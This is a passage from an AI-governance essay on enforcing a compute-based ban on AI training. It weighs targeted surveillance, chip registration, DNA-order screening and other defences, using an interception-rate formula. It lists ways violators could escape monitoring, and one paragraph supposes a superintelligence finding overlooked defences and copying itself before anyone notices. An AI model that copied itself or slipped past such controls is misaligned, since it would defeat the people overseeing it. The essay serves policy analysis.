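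Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay opposing the development of human-level general AI, claims that verifying its proposed limits would involve only a handful of large companies, which would supply technical readings but no data or models. The scheme is light mainly because its training limit is high, at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold in MIRI's draft ban. The essay concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, under its rules, and that better algorithms might require a lower limit.

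Targeting greatly reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of testing 100 million homes, only one flag in a thousand was correct. Suppose the authorities used the same test only on the homes of 50,000 skilled researchers, and that half of the 100 violators lived there. The test would flag about 50 violators and 50 innocent people, so about half the flags would be correct, which might be enough for a warrant.

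The authorities would also miss the other 50 violators completely. However closely they watch a group, they cannot stop more attempts than the group makes. If the people on the list made 90 of 100 attempts, the authorities could stop at most 90 per cent, far below the 99.9 per cent that the interception-rate formula requires.

Tracking purchases has the same problem. Even if chip registration covered 98.5 per cent of the 3.76 million data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, the remaining 56,000 could fill about 3,500 clusters of sixteen. People trying to avoid attention could also buy fewer chips at a time, or use AI to replace the expertise that would have put them on a list.

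Governments have the most experience with this design, and their experience suggests that high interception rates are hard to achieve. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, yet Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that the authorities confiscated about 1 per cent of criminal profits in the EU. The interception rate for illicit AI training could be very different, because money laundering is far more common than illicit training would be and the checks presumably deter some of it, but 1 per cent is far below 99.9 per cent.

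Being on the list would burden even people who never broke the ban, since the interviews and workplace monitoring could go on for decades. Scher warns that without safeguards his mechanisms could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes among the safest of them. A short list with published criteria would at least be easier for a court to review than a system that covers everyone.

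### Making a successful violation less harmful

The other three designs try to stop or find training runs, while defences would reduce the damage from a run that succeeds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It sorts the measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

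Defences would lower the required interception rate. If each successful run has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, and society will tolerate at most e expected catastrophes from n attempts, the authorities must stop a share of

p = 1 − e / (n × q).

With 100 attempts and a tolerance of 0.1 expected catastrophes, the share of attempts the authorities must intercept (p) is 99.9 per cent if every success is catastrophic. It falls to 99 per cent if the chance that a success is catastrophic (q) is one in ten, and to 90 per cent if q is one in a hundred. If defences reduced q to one in a thousand, the authorities would not have to intercept anybody.

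An engineered pathogen is the easiest example. Someone who trains a forbidden model at home and gets instructions from it for making a dangerous virus probably still needs to order DNA. A supplier that checks who its customers are and compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences can refuse the order without knowing about the illicit training. The check affects laboratories that order DNA, a much smaller group than computer owners, and it also works against someone who used a legal model or a textbook. But it fails if even one supplier does not screen, or if the violator can make the DNA themselves.

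The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening and plans for responding to cyberattacks among its examples of resilience. It describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, and the balance between attack and defence as still uncertain. So there is no good basis for choosing a value of q, and a government that relaxed its monitoring on an optimistic guess would be taking a large risk.

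A more basic objection from supporters of a ban is that no defence would be enough against superintelligence. *How to not build AGI* argues that nobody could control a superintelligence or predict what it would do. People design defences against attacks they can imagine, but a system much better than people at planning could look for one they had overlooked. It could also copy itself before anyone noticed, and if the defences failed, there might be nobody left to improve them.

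If this is right, defences cannot reduce q below the probability that a successful run produces a superintelligence. If that probability were 1 per cent, q would stay at 1 per cent even with perfect protection against engineered viruses and cyberattacks, and the authorities would still have to stop 90 out of 100 attempts.

One reply is that a superintelligence on a few hidden chips would face opponents with far more computing power. The ban would leave existing models in use, so defenders could run them in large data centres, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten doubts that anything trained at home could compete with them. This advantage would be temporary. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much computation as the 10^24 FLOP that sixteen H100s can perform in two years. More efficient training methods would close that gap in about 6 years if the compute requirement fell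 threefold each year, 15 years if it fell 1.5-fold and 65 years if it fell 1.1-fold. After that, somebody with sixteen chips could train a model as capable as the defenders' models, although the defenders could still run many more copies.

The case for defences depends on what an illicit run is likely to produce. Defences could be very useful against people who misuse a moderately dangerous model, who may be much more common than people who could build a superintelligence. But someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger will still want nearly every attempt stopped.

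### The four designs compared

The table applies the four parts of surveillance intensity to each design as it would work if home computers could complete a dangerous run.

| Design | People and machines watched | How often | How deeply | Interception rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-limiting computers | Chip factories, and owners of older machines if the law covers them | Constantly inside the machine, but with no reports | Nothing leaves the machine | Unchanged, though the chip stops many attempts itself |
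| Yes-or-no checks | Every machine with the equipment | Constantly by software, rarely by people | One answer a week, and much more after an alarm | Unchanged |
| Targeting | Tens of thousands of people, plus firms and large buyers | Regularly, for decades | Deeply, including interviews and work computers | Unchanged, and out of reach if others make many attempts |
| Defences | Suppliers of dangerous materials and their customers | At each order | Customer identity and the contents of the order | Lower for misuse, but hardly lower for superintelligence |

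Combining the designs would help less than you might expect from the table, because the same people could escape several of them. Someone with an old gaming computer and no record of AI work would have no guarantee processor to block or report a training run, and there would be no reason to put them on a list. Only the defences would still apply to them.

Together, the designs would work better against larger clusters. A company with a few hundred chips has to buy them, replace them when they fail and employ people who understand them. Guarantee processors would cover its newer chips, and the purchases and staff could draw attention to the older ones.
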